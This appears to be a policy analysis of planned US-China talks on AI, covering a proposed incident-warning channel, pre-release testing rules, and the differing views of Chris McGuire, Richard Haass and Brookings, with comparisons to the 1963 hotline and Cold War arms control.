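The two governments left most of the practical details for later. On November 10, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The 1963 hotline took about ten weeks to enter service, so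 the delay is not alarming by itself. But the hotline only had to carry messages between two capitals, while the AI channel also requires the governments to decide which of a commercial product's many failures deserve a warning.

On November 24 the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next round as planned for that month. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This is a promising subject for rivals. Unlike a cap on computing power, a rule requiring developers to test their models before release protects the country that enforces it even if the other does nothing, because an unsafe model often does its first damage at home. But testing takes time, and a government that believes it is in a close race may not want the delay.

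### McGuire and the purpose of the talks

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who in September thought an arms control deal extremely unlikely for now, would use talks more ambitiously than Haass would. His earlier article *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommends, in its full title, "targeted dialogue" together with "maximum pressure." He has also written that one goal should be safety agreements that would probably place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities." The wording recalls the competitive motives behind SALT I.

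Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes this passage and objects that McGuire treats a dialogue about reducing risk as if it were a negotiation over an arms control deal. The objection is strong when applied to the incident channel. If American officials arrive looking for limits on Chinese models, their Chinese counterparts have a reason to reveal as little as possible about what those models can do and how they have failed, which is the information a warning system needs.

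McGuire can reply that warnings do not limit the most dangerous AI development, and that Beijing will not accept limits merely because its officials meet regularly with Americans. Cold War history partly supports him. Moscow agreed to abolish its intermediate-range missiles in 1987 only after the United States had deployed its own in Europe. But Washington and Moscow had opened their hotline in 1963 without waiting for a deal on missiles.

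Haass agrees with parts of both positions. His 2017 case for consultations and his defense of the Russian meeting put him close to the Brookings argument. But he also wanted an international regime for AI, which would eventually need the kind of rules McGuire has in mind. Haass and McGuire differ mainly over what should come first. Haass would hold regular meetings whether or not a deal seemed likely, while McGuire would combine narrower talks with pressure intended to make a deal more likely.

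Beijing could demand looser controls on advanced chips in exchange for the next round of talks. McGuire's commitment to maximum pressure suggests that he would refuse. Haass's response is harder to predict, because he would give up a summit for Taiwan's sake but in 2023 was unsure what Washington's technology restrictions were for.
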